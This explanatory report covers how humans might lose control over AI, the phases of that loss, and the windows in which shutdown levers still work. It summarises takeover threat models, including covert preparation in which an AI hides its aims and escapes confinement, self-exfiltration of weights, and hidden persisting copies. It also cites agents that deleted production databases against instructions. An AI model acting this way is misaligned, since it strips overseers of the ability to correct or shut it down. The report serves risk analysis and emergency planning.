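# Stages of losing control over AI and how long humans could still reverse it

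## What loss of control, phases, levers and windows mean

Loss of control over AI means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Governments and AI companies have begun to plan for it because AI systems now carry out long tasks with wide access to computers and little supervision, and a system that nobody could stop might do great harm. Most researchers describe the loss as a process that starts while people can still easily correct the problem and ends when they no longer can. The length of this process matters because it limits how long people have to regain control.

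The terms "direct", "correct" and "shut down" follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). Other definitions differ on whether people could ever regain control. Directing a system means setting it a task and having it pursue that task rather than another. Correcting it means changing how it behaves afterwards, for instance by retraining it, rewriting its instructions or withdrawing permissions. Shutting it down means stopping every running copy, which may take more than switching off one machine.

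People can lose one of these abilities and keep the rest. A system might disregard its instructions but still stop when someone cuts the power. Another might do exactly what its operators ask but be hard to shut down because a hospital cannot safely go an hour without it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) says human control "is not a binary state". The system's behaviour also matters, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats a system that actively resists correction as qualitatively harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable.

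### Agents, weights and rogue deployments

Most of the concern is about AI agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as AI that can plan towards goals, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. An agent might create files, use websites or delegate work to other agents.

An AI agent is built around a trained model, which consists of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, or many copies of it at once, without repeating the training. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds that each copy still needs computing power, energy and upkeep, so the number of copies is a poor measure of what they can accomplish. The agent also includes software that gives the model tools, memory and passwords. The same weights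 can therefore be harmless in a chat window but have serious effects inside a power company's network. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and they cannot recall the copies afterward.

A rogue deployment is a model running without its developer's safety measures, on the developer's own computers or elsewhere. The model itself, a thief or an employee might start one. The term comes from Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*.

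### Four phases

Writers on loss of control divide the process into different stages and use different names for them. This report uses four phases as a common vocabulary: deployment, entrenchment, resource consolidation and disempowerment. The phases combine several authors' terms, and no research field or standards body has adopted them.

In the deployment phase, people use AI systems inside or outside a company and give them access to tools, data and networks. Systems that developers use internally can have more reach than any they sell. They may read private code, connect to other AI systems and launch new training runs, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes the resources a system can reach (its affordances) from what it is authorised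 to do with them (its permissions). During deployment, people still set both and can usually withdraw either without much loss.

The entrenchment phase begins when removing the systems becomes costly or difficult. This can happen openly, as an organisation hands over work until it has no other way of doing it, even though it still has the legal right and the technical means to switch the systems off. It can also happen through hidden copies. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that an organisation believes it has shut down but that persist as a "shadow population", consuming resources and acting without oversight. Spare staff and backup systems help against dependence but not against hidden copies, which somebody has to find.

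In the resource consolidation phase, the systems gain computing power, money, influence or physical capacity that does not depend on their overseers' consent. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists what an AI system would need to function at global scale: data centres, networks, power, production and robots. As long as people control these, they can cut a system off from them, though doing so might cause terrible harm. The phase could be slow. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) raises the possibility of a long struggle between people and superintelligent AI systems, since power takes time to accrue.

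In the disempowerment phase, nothing humans could do would change the outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki describe this endpoint as one where humans have permanently lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, along with every realistic means of regaining it. People might still be alive and even prosperous.

A real case could skip a phase or run through two at once. A country that slowly handed its administration to obedient software could reach the last phase without any rogue deployment. Stolen weights could spread across many computers before their developer had put the model to work.

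### Levers, windows and the response delay

A lever is a way for people to stop, correct, weaken or replace an AI system. Examples include revoking a password, cutting the power to a data centre, and going back to the methods that the system replaced. A window is the time during which a given lever would still work.

Each window belongs to one lever, so some can be open while others are shut. Once a model's weights have been copied to outside computers, its developer can no longer stop it by switching off its own data centre, but hosting companies may still be able to find and remove the copies. Asking whether it is "too late" therefore makes sense only for a particular lever. Gruetzemacher names one short window, the self-exfiltration window, which opens when a highly capable system becomes operationally independent and lasts until it has redundant infrastructure. Until then, the system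 still depends on computers and networks that people can identify.

Whether a lever helps comes down to an inequality:

> time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the lever stops working

The sum on the left is the response delay. Time on both sides runs from when the trouble starts, which may be well before anyone knows about it.

This example uses invented round numbers. On day 0, an agent at a software company starts an unauthorised copy of itself on the company's servers. Staff notice on day 3. By day 4, the copy has its own accounts, so revoking the original agent's passwords no longer affects it. On day 10, the copy sends its weights to rented machines elsewhere. By day 40, it is running on too many machines for hosting companies to clear.

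| Lever | Notice | Decide | Act | Response delay | Stops working | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke the agent's passwords | 3 days | 1 day | 1 day | 5 days | Day 4 | Too late |
| Shut down the data centre | 3 days | 4 days | 1 day | 8 days | Day 10 | In time |
| Have hosting companies block and remove copies | 3 days | 10 days | 20 days | 33 days | Day 40 | In time |

If the copy works twice as fast, the windows shrink to 2, 5 and 20 days, and all three levers fail. If better monitoring lets staff notice after one day instead of three, the delays fall to 3, 6 and 31 days, which is still too long for every lever. But if managers have also agreed beforehand that such an alarm justifies shutting the data centre, that decision takes one day instead of four. The delay for that lever then falls to 3 days, within its 5-day window.

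How far real windows might shrink depends partly on how long takeoff lasts. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, and it is called fast if it lasts months or less and slow if it lasts years. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 slows, holds its pace or, if AI speeds up AI research itself, accelerates dramatically.

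Deciding what to do tends to involve many people. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes the process inside one AI lab. Monitoring software raises an alert, safety and security teams investigate it, and an executive safety officer, review committees and the board oversee their work. Governments may get involved even later. California's law SB 53 requires the lab to report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. Officials who rely on an ordinary report could therefore start deliberating two weeks after the company did.

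Automatic mechanisms remove most of this delay. Gruetzemacher models them on the rules that halt share trading when prices fall steeply and the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor when readings cross a limit. Automatic mechanisms also go off by mistake. A company can tolerate a false alarm that stops one data centre, but Gruetzemacher thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for shutting down power or production on a wide scale.

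Whether a lever has "worked" depends on whether the aim is to contain a system or to neutralise it, a distinction Gruetzemacher draws. If people cut the networks and then restore them while a dormant copy survives on scattered home devices, they have delayed the threat without removing it, though the delay may be valuable.

### What an intervention needs besides time

Even while a window is open, people may be unable to use the lever. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, an intervention is practical only if people can see the dangerous activity and locate its source, someone has effective authority to act, and it is possible to interrupt the relevant parts while essential services continue.

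Each condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Tests before release may miss behaviour that appears only in use, and AI systems can make more decisions than people can inspect. If the activity runs across several machines, companies and countries, stopping one instance helps only if the others depend on it or someone can stop them too. Formal authority is of little use to an official who lacks the information to judge the case or the practical ability to refuse. An organisation that has never tested its fallback for essential services does not know whether the fallback works.

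Sienicki and Sienicki also write the capacity to intervene as a function of six factors:

*C*<sub>int</sub> = *f*(localisation, observability, authority, isolation, dependence, fallback)

The function *f* is unspecified and the factors have no numbers, so the expression works as a checklist but cannot yield a score. Its last two entries cover what is needed to keep services going, namely how much important functions depend on the system and how much independent capacity could replace it. Redundancy helps when a second, separate system keeps a hospital open during a shutdown, but extra copies of the dangerous system make the shutdown harder.

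The conditions do not have to be met in order. An automatic limit can stop an agent before anyone understands what it was doing, and a ban on certain actions can prevent harm that nobody has detected. A lever can also lose its usefulness gradually. Once other people or machines have acted on a system's harmful outputs, stopping the system may prevent further damage but does not undo the earlier damage. Treating a window as either open or shut is therefore a simplification, and it makes late action look more effective than it is.

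### Speed and clarity

How fast a window closes doesn't determine how easy the closing is to notice. Gruetzemacher contrasts a cascade, in which many AI systems trigger one another faster than people can oversee them, with slow capture, in which dependence grows and human skills decline over years. A cascade may resemble a stock-market flash crash, which is over quickly but easy to see. Slow capture leaves ample time to act, but perhaps no day on which anyone feels the need to, so nearly all the delay in responding would come from the time it takes to notice the problem.

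Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. Clinicians could easily miss such a decline while working with the AI, and it takes a test without the AI to reveal it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same concern about whole institutions, where small decreases in human control might go unnoticed until people have already ceded their authority.

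The two patterns can also follow one another. *Q&A* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, applies Hemingway's line about going bankrupt to loss of control: "Gradually, and then suddenly." The institute has proposed five warning levels for the risk. In IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the lowest level means normal operation with no indicators observed in research, testing or production. That could be because nothing is wrong or because nobody has looked in the right place. A slow takeoff is therefore not automatically safer than a fast one. It lengthens the windows, but people may not notice that time is running out.

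### Kinds of evidence

Nobody has observed an AI system pass through all four phases, and waiting for better evidence uses up the time in which humans could still reverse a loss of control. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may lock in measures that do not work, while acting late may leave society exposed.

The available evidence is of several kinds, most of which bear on only part of the inequality. Severity scales rank possible outcomes but don't include timing. Published scenarios show where a human decision might matter, on dates their writers chose. Takeoff models help to estimate how long windows last, using assumptions about how fast research can go. Crisis exercises provide evidence about the response delay, although the players know that nothing real is at stake. The 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company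 that hosts AI models, provides actual dates, but only for one case. Monitoring data show what current tools catch, not what they miss. Past uses of levers by companies and governments suggest how long people take to pull them, but don't prove that the levers would work against a system that resists. Epidemics and biological invasions provide many finished attempts at containment, both successful and failed, although viruses and weeds don't plan around the people trying to contain them.

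## How theorists divide the path from deployment to disempowerment

Theorists who divide the path into stages disagree mainly about what moves events from one stage to the next. In Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), an AI system carries out a plan. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research describe companies and governments giving AI more and more access until a malfunction could do enormous damage. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that humans could lose control without any AI system planning it, because economies and governments stop needing people.

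Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the people overseeing them, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they no longer decide much themselves. The two cases differ in what people could do to reverse the loss and in how likely anything is to prompt them to try.

### Bostrom's covert preparation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a takeover by a single AI system in four phases. In the pre-criticality phase, researchers build a "seed AI" that can improve its own intelligence, though at first its programmers make most of the improvements. The recursive self-improvement phase begins when the system becomes better at designing AI than its programmers. Each improvement then makes the next one easier, and by the end of this phase the system is far more intelligent than any person.

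In the covert preparation phase, the system works out a long-term plan and hides its abilities and aims. If its developers have confined it to an isolated computer, it might hack its way out or persuade someone to connect it to the internet. It can then gather computing power, money and human helpers. The overt implementation phase starts once the system is strong enough not to need secrecy. It might attack people first to remove any opposition, or it might ignore them and build over the land they live on.

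*Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, lists the skills that would matter most to an AI attempting such a takeover: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. A system need not start with all of them, since one that is good at AI research could use that skill to develop the rest. Bostrom calls a skill a "superpower" only if the system is substantially better at it than the rest of civilisation combined.

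In the first phase, every method of stopping the AI works. During self-improvement, the developers still own the hardware and could switch it off, though they might have little time. In the covert phase, unplugging a computer or closing a cloud account may still work, but nobody sees a reason to do either. By the overt phase, no method works. People would therefore notice the danger only after they could no longer reverse it, so deciding faster wouldn't help. Only measures that don't depend on someone noticing would help, such as limits on access that developers set beforehand.

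The length of the covert phase is unclear. Bostrom offers the sequence as an illustration and expects that a superintelligent system might find a quicker route. He also mentions slower routes, such as manipulating politics or financial markets, which would leave people more time.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a similarly large gain in power. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis replies that a much larger earlier increase had no such effect. An advanced AI might be smarter than people without controlling them, just as an elephant is smarter than a mouse but hardly controls it.

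A commenter in the same discussion adds that human capabilities have grown enormously over the past 20,000 years because people accumulated knowledge and technology, not because they became more intelligent. If an AI system also had to build up equipment and practical experience, covert preparation would take longer and leave more traces. The commenter grants that a system could learn much of what people already know. That would save it a lot of time, but it would still need machines and materials.

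Bostrom's system could pass through all four phases without ever being released to customers. AI companies, however, have widely deployed each generation of their systems, and the Apollo model starts from that deployment.

### Apollo Research's state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues begin with the choices people make about where to use AI. They define a deployment context as a task combined with a setting. Within the same army, a system that transcribes old documents carries much less risk than one that selects targets. Their high-stakes settings include critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research.

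Some theorists expect organisations to be careful at first and then to relax. As AI systems become more capable, the rewards for using them in sensitive settings grow, and an organisation that holds back may fall behind its competitors. Organisations therefore use AI in more settings and give it more ways to act and more permissions. Eventually, society reaches a "state of vulnerability", in which some AI system has, or could obtain, enough capability and access to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong.

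People can bring this state about themselves, by misjudging a system or by knowingly accepting more risk. An AI system can also bring it about by getting round its restrictions and acquiring resources that nobody meant it to have. Stix and colleagues do not know where the threshold lies. Sienicki and Sienicki write the underlying problem as a gap between the capabilities of AI and people's capacity to control it:

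*G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*)

Nobody has a common scale for the two quantities, so the formula cannot locate the threshold either. Knowing whether the gap is widening also helps little, because a widening gap may still leave an ample safety margin and a constant one may have been dangerous all along.

Once society is vulnerable, a loss of control needs only a trigger. The trigger could be misalignment, meaning that a system's goals differ from what people intended, or a pure malfunction, in which a system stops working properly although nothing is wrong with its goals. For example, when users asked some early GPT models about one very rare string of characters, the models explained the word "distribute" instead, a harmless fault that nobody had predicted.

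From there, the trigger may never come, it may cause a loss of control at once, or the loss of control may be "suspended" until later. During suspension, an AI system might be quietly accumulating resources, or safeguards might be holding it back, and people may not know which. Stix and colleagues compare every deployment to a roll of the dice because any change in the system's abilities or access can alter the odds.

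#### Is an encounter very likely?

Stix and colleagues conclude that society will very likely face a loss-of-control threat eventually. Their main reason is that even if researchers solved misalignment, nobody could guarantee that a system would never malfunction over years of use. This is true, but it isn't enough to establish their conclusion.

Suppose that *p* is the chance in any one year that a malfunction leads to a loss of control. If *p* stays the same, the chance of at least one such event in *n* years is:

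1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With an invented value of 1% for *p*, the chance of an encounter is about 39% after 50 years and 63% after 100 years, and it keeps climbing towards certainty. But if better safeguards halved *p* every year from the same 1%, the total chance over all future years would be only about 2%. Showing that an encounter is very likely therefore requires showing that the annual risk does not shrink too quickly, as well as that it never reaches zero. Stix and colleagues do give grounds for pessimism, since they expect access to keep widening, which could raise the annual risk.

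The argument also depends partly on the definition of vulnerability, which assumes a system with enough capability and access to cause a loss of control when a trigger comes. Most malfunctions would not be such triggers, because the fault would have to occur somewhere important and get past whatever safeguards remained. Stix and colleagues give no numerical estimate. They use the precautionary principle to argue that, because nobody can prove the situation is safe, we should assume it isn't. That seems a sensible rule for emergency planning, but it is not evidence that the event is probable.

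#### Could people keep it suspended?

Stix and colleagues would prefer that society avoid the state of vulnerability. They would rule out some uses of AI, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits. If society becomes vulnerable anyway, they propose holding it in "perennial suspension" through rules on acceptable deployments, tests before release, technical limits on what systems can do, constant monitoring and emergency plans that are easy to carry out.

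Taken literally, the proposal conflicts with the paper's own definition, under which a suspended loss of control is one that will happen later. A more useful reading is that people should keep the annual risk of losing control very low and maintain their ability to intervene. That may be feasible for a while, but the competitive pressure that led companies to give AI systems broader permissions would also push them to reduce safeguards.

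Years without an incident would also be hard to interpret, because they could mean either that the safeguards work or that a misaligned system is waiting for a good moment to act. Pure malfunctions are easier to assess. Their timing isn't strategic, so a long record without serious faults is some evidence about the risk of another.

If suspension fails, people might still contain what Apollo calls a bounded loss of control, at great cost, but they could do nothing about a strict one. The model leaves out human disempowerment as too uncertain for its method.

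### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems have always needed human work and thought. People easily overlook this dependence because they have never seen a society without it. If AI replaces human work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.

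In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national output for over a century. Businesses have reason to make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI did most of the work, money would stop flowing mainly to workers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones, whereas AI could eventually do those as well. The workers' share held steady through a century of mechanisation, but no machine in that period could do this, so we can't tell from the past whether economies would adapt to AI.

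Several pressures would push businesses to adopt AI even if nobody wanted the end result. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that delegates more. AI systems cost little to copy, while a human expert takes years to train. Labour laws and payroll taxes add to the cost of employing people. Companies and students may also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, so the people who could have taken the work back may be gone before the AI is ready.

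Something similar could happen to culture. Ideologies that badly harmed the communities holding them have tended to disappear along with those communities. An ideology that AI systems spread among themselves could outlast the human communities it harmed. States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictatorship needs people to staff its security services. A government that funded itself with taxes from AI companies and used AI to keep order would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

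These changes reinforce one another because each form of human influence relies on others that are weakening at the same time. For example, voters might try to protect their incomes through laws, but companies that profit from AI could use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while AI systems make a growing share of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities such as land and energy, even though the economy as a whole is wealthy. They present these as a milder and a more extreme scenario, and do not claim that one must lead to the other. If the two did occur in sequence, however, early good news could be misleading. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete,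 so anyone using wages as a warning sign would be falsely reassured for most of that time.

Switching off a faulty system would help little here, since every system might be doing exactly what its owner asked. The remaining options are political and collective: regulation, redistribution, strikes and boycotts. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the same path from capable AI to the displacement of workers and then to a loss of human autonomy. People may welcome the first step for its benefits, so most efforts to manage the risk would come later, when AI is already spreading through society. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

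*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a sudden collapse from which it cannot recover. By the time of the trigger, people would have missed most of the chances to prevent the collapse, perhaps years earlier, though investigators would naturally concentrate on the trigger.

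### Does AI's gain have to be people's loss?

Bostrom's sequence relies on AI gaining power at people's expense. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, argues that this step needs more argument than it usually gets. "Power" can mean the ability to achieve things or the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. Someone can gain the first kind without others losing out, as when a person makes a fortune by discovering a cure for cancer and other people live longer. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power concerns this first kind, so it doesn't follow directly that people will lose anything.

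Bales also separates three losses that the word "disempowerment" can cover:

- Domination: AI systems hold illegitimate power over people.
- Incapacitation: people can no longer obtain what they need for a good life.
- Disenfranchisement: humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation.

One of these losses can occur without the others. If people kept the Earth and lived well on it while AI systems settled the rest of the galaxy, humanity would be largely disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Some would hardly call that a catastrophe, and Bales leaves open whether it counts as disempowerment.

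An AI system might seek power over people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. A weak system could not get that power, and a very strong one might not need it, because human workers would add little and human resistance would pose no threat. The argument therefore depends on a "Goldilocks zone" of capability between the two. Even there, trade might serve the system better than force, because people under attack could retaliate with the help of other AI systems, and the attacker could not be sure of winning.

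AI systems could also harm people by taking resources that people need. This route requires no Goldilocks zone, but it does require systems with very broad goals. A system that aims to make as much money as possible, forever, might always have a use for more resources, while one that only advises on a single share purchase within the next minute has no use for a country's farmland.

Bales concludes that people could be mildly disempowered in many ways, but radical disempowerment is most plausible if AI becomes extremely powerful and pursues unlimited goals. In 2024, Bales thought the case for expecting this was speculative. AI systems have become much more capable since then, so the assumptions about capability look less remote. But greater capability doesn't show that systems will have unlimited goals, or that force would serve them better than trade.

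This objection weakens Bostrom's model more than that of Kulveit and colleagues, because Bales deliberately leaves out the slower routes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that people can lose control because AI disrupts things they depend on, even if AI gains no control. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require a superintelligent or ambitious system, but it does require AI that is cheap and good enough to replace people almost everywhere, which is also a strong assumption.

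Bales's analysis also suggests options that the stage models tend to neglect. People might bargain with AI systems, threaten retaliation, or ally with some systems against others. These would be poor substitutes for an off switch, but they could remain available after one stopped working.

### Comparing the models

The three stage models fit the four phases only roughly.

| | Bostrom | Stix and colleagues | Kulveit and colleagues |
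|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Pre-criticality and self-improvement inside one project | Competition widens deployment contexts, affordances and permissions | Businesses, media and governments adopt AI under competitive pressure |
| Entrenchment | Covert preparation: concealment and escape | State of vulnerability, with loss of control perhaps suspended | Institutions no longer need human work, and people stop learning the skills |
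| Resource consolidation | Covert preparation: computing power, money and human helpers | May come before or during the state of vulnerability | Relative disempowerment: AI commands a growing share of resources |
| Disempowerment | Overt implementation | Outside the model, apart from extinction | Absolute disempowerment, or relative disempowerment that has become permanent |
| What drives events | One system's plan | Competition, then misalignment or malfunction | Competition and mutual reinforcement among institutions |
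| Most useful levers | Limits and tests before the covert phase | Restricted access, monitoring and emergency plans | Regulation, redistribution and collective action |

In Bostrom's model, AI becomes entrenched by hiding, while under gradual disempowerment it does so because people depend on it. In the Apollo model, AI can also become entrenched because people are reluctant to withdraw the access they have given it.

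### Objections to dividing the path into stages

Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that real events may skip phases or run them together, and add that a path can begin partway along. In the Apollo model, for example, an AI system may need to acquire resources before society becomes vulnerable.

Different institutions can also be at different stages. A bank might be unable to operate without its AI while a neighbouring hospital is still running a trial. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues more generally that control depends on who is supposed to have it and at what level. A person can lose control of a small task while keeping control of the larger purpose it serves. There may therefore be no single stage that the world is in. Defenders of stage models can reply that the stages should describe particular systems and institutions. This seems right, but it gives up the single timeline that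 makes the models attractive.

The final phase might not be permanent. Bales mentions that an AI system could disempower people while they were still a threat, then leave them alone once it had become too powerful for them to threaten. One could answer that a temporary loss of power was never true disempowerment, but then nobody living through a loss could know whether it was true disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people's failure to recover by a certain date does not prove that they never could. Anyone claiming that the final phase has arrived would have to explain why no realistic way back remains.

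A sequence can also seem more probable than it is, because each step sounds natural after the one before. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that every transition needs its own evidence. If a path had four transitions, each with an invented 80% chance of following from the last, the whole path would have a chance of only about 41%. Other paths to the same outcome would add to the total. Sienicki and Sienicki express the overall probability of permanent loss as:

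*P*(*E*) = *P*(*C*)(1 − *Q*) + *P*(*E* and not *C*)

Here, *E* is a permanent loss, such as extinction or disempowerment, and *C* is a civilisation-scale catastrophe. *Q* is the chance that humanity avoids every permanent loss if *C* happens. The last term covers permanent losses that happen without *C*, including gradual disempowerment. Anyone who considers only sudden takeovers in effect sets that term to zero, usually without saying why.

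The formula helps keep track of the quantities involved, but neither it nor the stage models supply any numbers. Through careful argument, theorists can show that a path is coherent, find a missing step, as Bales does, and identify where an intervention might interrupt events. But they cannot work out by argument alone how likely the path is or how many weeks or decades each phase would take, because the answers depend on facts about AI systems and institutions.

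Perhaps the most practical worry is that people who have learned a stage model will wait for a sign of the next stage. In Bostrom's covert phase, the system tries to hide any such sign. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, the early sign is misleading. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* repeats their call for research into the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised, and suggests that long-term studies might detect the decline before the worst effects. Until researchers find such thresholds, the absence of an expected sign is weak evidence of safety.

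A better use of the stage models is to identify the means of control people should have and then test those controls. For example, a hospital could run a ward without its AI for a day. This drill would not expose a system that was hiding its intentions, which is a real limitation if Bostrom is right. But it would reveal growing dependence while there was still time to retrain staff, whether or not events followed any theorist's sequence.

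## Scales that grade how severe a loss of control is

Stage models describe the sequence of steps by which people might lose control of AI, but they do not grade how severe a particular event is. Several groups have proposed scales that do, partly because experts disagree about how serious an event must be to count as a loss of control.

In 2025, an AI coding agent wiped a production database (the live data a service runs on) although its user had told it not to change anything. Under a literal reading of the EU's code of practice, this was a loss of control because the user could not reliably direct the agent. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 used the term only where there was "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues point out that the event doesn't count under that definition, because regaining control was simple.

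In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues changed the wording to require that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". The new wording includes cases where recovery is very difficult but possible, which the older phrase left unclear. The database deletion still doesn't count, because Bengio and colleagues separate loss of control from the malfunctions of present-day systems.

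RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* defines loss of control as human oversight no longer adequately constraining an autonomous AI. The definition in a bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 includes any behavior contrary to a system's instructions, which would cover the database case. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, most writers treat loss of control as a hazardous state that may lead to harm, but some consider it a harm in itself.

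These differences matter in practice because laws now use the term. Officials may ignore the reports if every disobedient coding agent counts, but if the term covers only the end of civilisation, nobody has to report anything until it is too late. Stix and colleagues argue that the drafters of the EU code did not intend the broad reading. The code lists loss of control as a "systemic risk", which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale, and the loss of one database would not meet either condition. That seems right, although some accidents are larger. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon Web Services coding agent that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025. The agent deleted and rebuilt the production environment, and the service was down for 13 hours.

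### How Apollo built its three grades

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research studied the scenarios researchers write to find out what they mean by loss of control. They searched 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies for passages that explain in some detail how an AI system brings about a bad outcome. They kept those that fit at least one of four definitions, which came from the EU code, the 2025 safety report, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities. This left 40 scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate what the outcome would cost.

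The scale was meant to place each scenario on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people the event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more damage and to halt the damage already under way. It doesn't include repair, so a company that stops its coding agent within a minute has ended the incident even if it never gets its data back.

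Stix and colleagues use economic cost as a proxy for both axes, reasoning that worse disasters and longer ones both cost more. The estimates are rough. In one scenario, a security AI decides that human administrators are a risk and locks them out, and hospitals and ports across the United States slow drastically. To estimate the cost, they calculated what Hurricane Maria, which did damage worth 87% of Puerto Rico's yearly output, would have cost if it had hit the whole country equally hard. They did the same with the milder Hurricane Sandy and averaged the two, which gave $13.3 trillion, within a range of $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion.

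They then converted dollars into a score:

> score = 100 × log<sub>10</sub>(cost in dollars) / log<sub>10</sub>(5.5 × 10<sup>14</sup>)

A cost of $1 scores 0 and a cost of $550 trillion scores 100. The score is 100 times the base-10 logarithm of the cost in dollars, divided by about 14.74, which is the logarithm of 550 trillion. A cost of $1.4 billion scores about 62 (100 × 9.146 / 14.74), and a cost of $30 billion scores about 71 (100 × 10.477 / 14.74). Each tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points.

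The figure of $1.4 billion marks the first boundary. In 2011, the US Department of Homeland Security led an assessment of which events would matter at a national level, and set the bar for cyberattacks on data at $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted this for inflation. The second boundary is existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Between them, the two boundaries separate three grades:

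- Deviation: some harm or inconvenience that people can easily contain, costing less than $1.4 billion.
- Bounded loss of control: great damage or suffering that is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control: harm that is maximal and permanent, such as human extinction.

Both the deleted database and an unwanted purchase by OpenAI's Operator agent, whose user had asked it only to find the cheapest option, are deviations. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded and four are strict. The formula gives these scores for a selection of them:

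| Outcome | Estimated cost | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI hacks financial systems and steals "billions of dollars" | $3 billion | 64 | Bounded |
| An email assistant gradually makes its users more anxious | $6.3 billion a year | 66 | Bounded |
| AI-run energy systems cause three months of blackouts in the US and EU | $2.26 trillion | 84 | Bounded |
| A security AI locks administrators out of essential systems | $13.3 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
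| People shut down an automated economy, with decades of dislocation | $16.7 trillion | 90 | Bounded |
| Human extinction | $543.5 trillion | 100 | Strict |

### What the scores leave out

The scale has separate axes for severity and persistence, but Stix and colleagues use the same cost estimate for both, so every scenario lies on the diagonal of their graph. They acknowledge this, explaining that the scenarios contain too little information about persistence for a separate estimate. They consider the two roughly equivalent in the cases they plotted. That may be true of those cases, but using a single estimate is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know whether an event is reversible. Two accidents that each cost $5 billion would both score 66, even if engineers ended one by cutting the power and the other came from an agent that nobody could remove. Anyone grading a real event,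 such as the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, would have to judge persistence separately.

The email assistant shows how this can go wrong. Stix and colleagues assume it gives an extra 1% of American adults an anxiety disorder and count one year of medical costs, but in the original story people take years to notice the pattern. Counting ten years of the same costs would raise the score from 66 to 73. The scenario also counts as bounded loss of control, which by definition is difficult to contain, but nothing in the story suggests that anyone tried to withdraw the assistant and failed.

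The lower boundary is less well supported than it looks on the graph. Stix and colleagues found no scenarios below it and infer that researchers do not use "loss of control" for small events. But they had chosen works that discuss the implications of future AI progress, and such works rarely describe incidents as small as an afternoon's disruption at a software company. The gap above the boundary is also narrow. They give the range of plotted costs as starting at $30 billion, but their own table of estimates includes the theft at $3 billion, only about twice the threshold. That figure is their reading of the phrase "billions of dollars" in the story. If the phrase had been "hundreds of millions", the theft would have been classed as a deviation.

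An event's grade also depends on the choice of threshold. The same US assessment set a much lower threshold, $100 million, for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. If an AI system did $500 million of damage to a power grid, it would be a national-level event by the infrastructure standard, but on Apollo's scale it would score 59 and be classed as a deviation.

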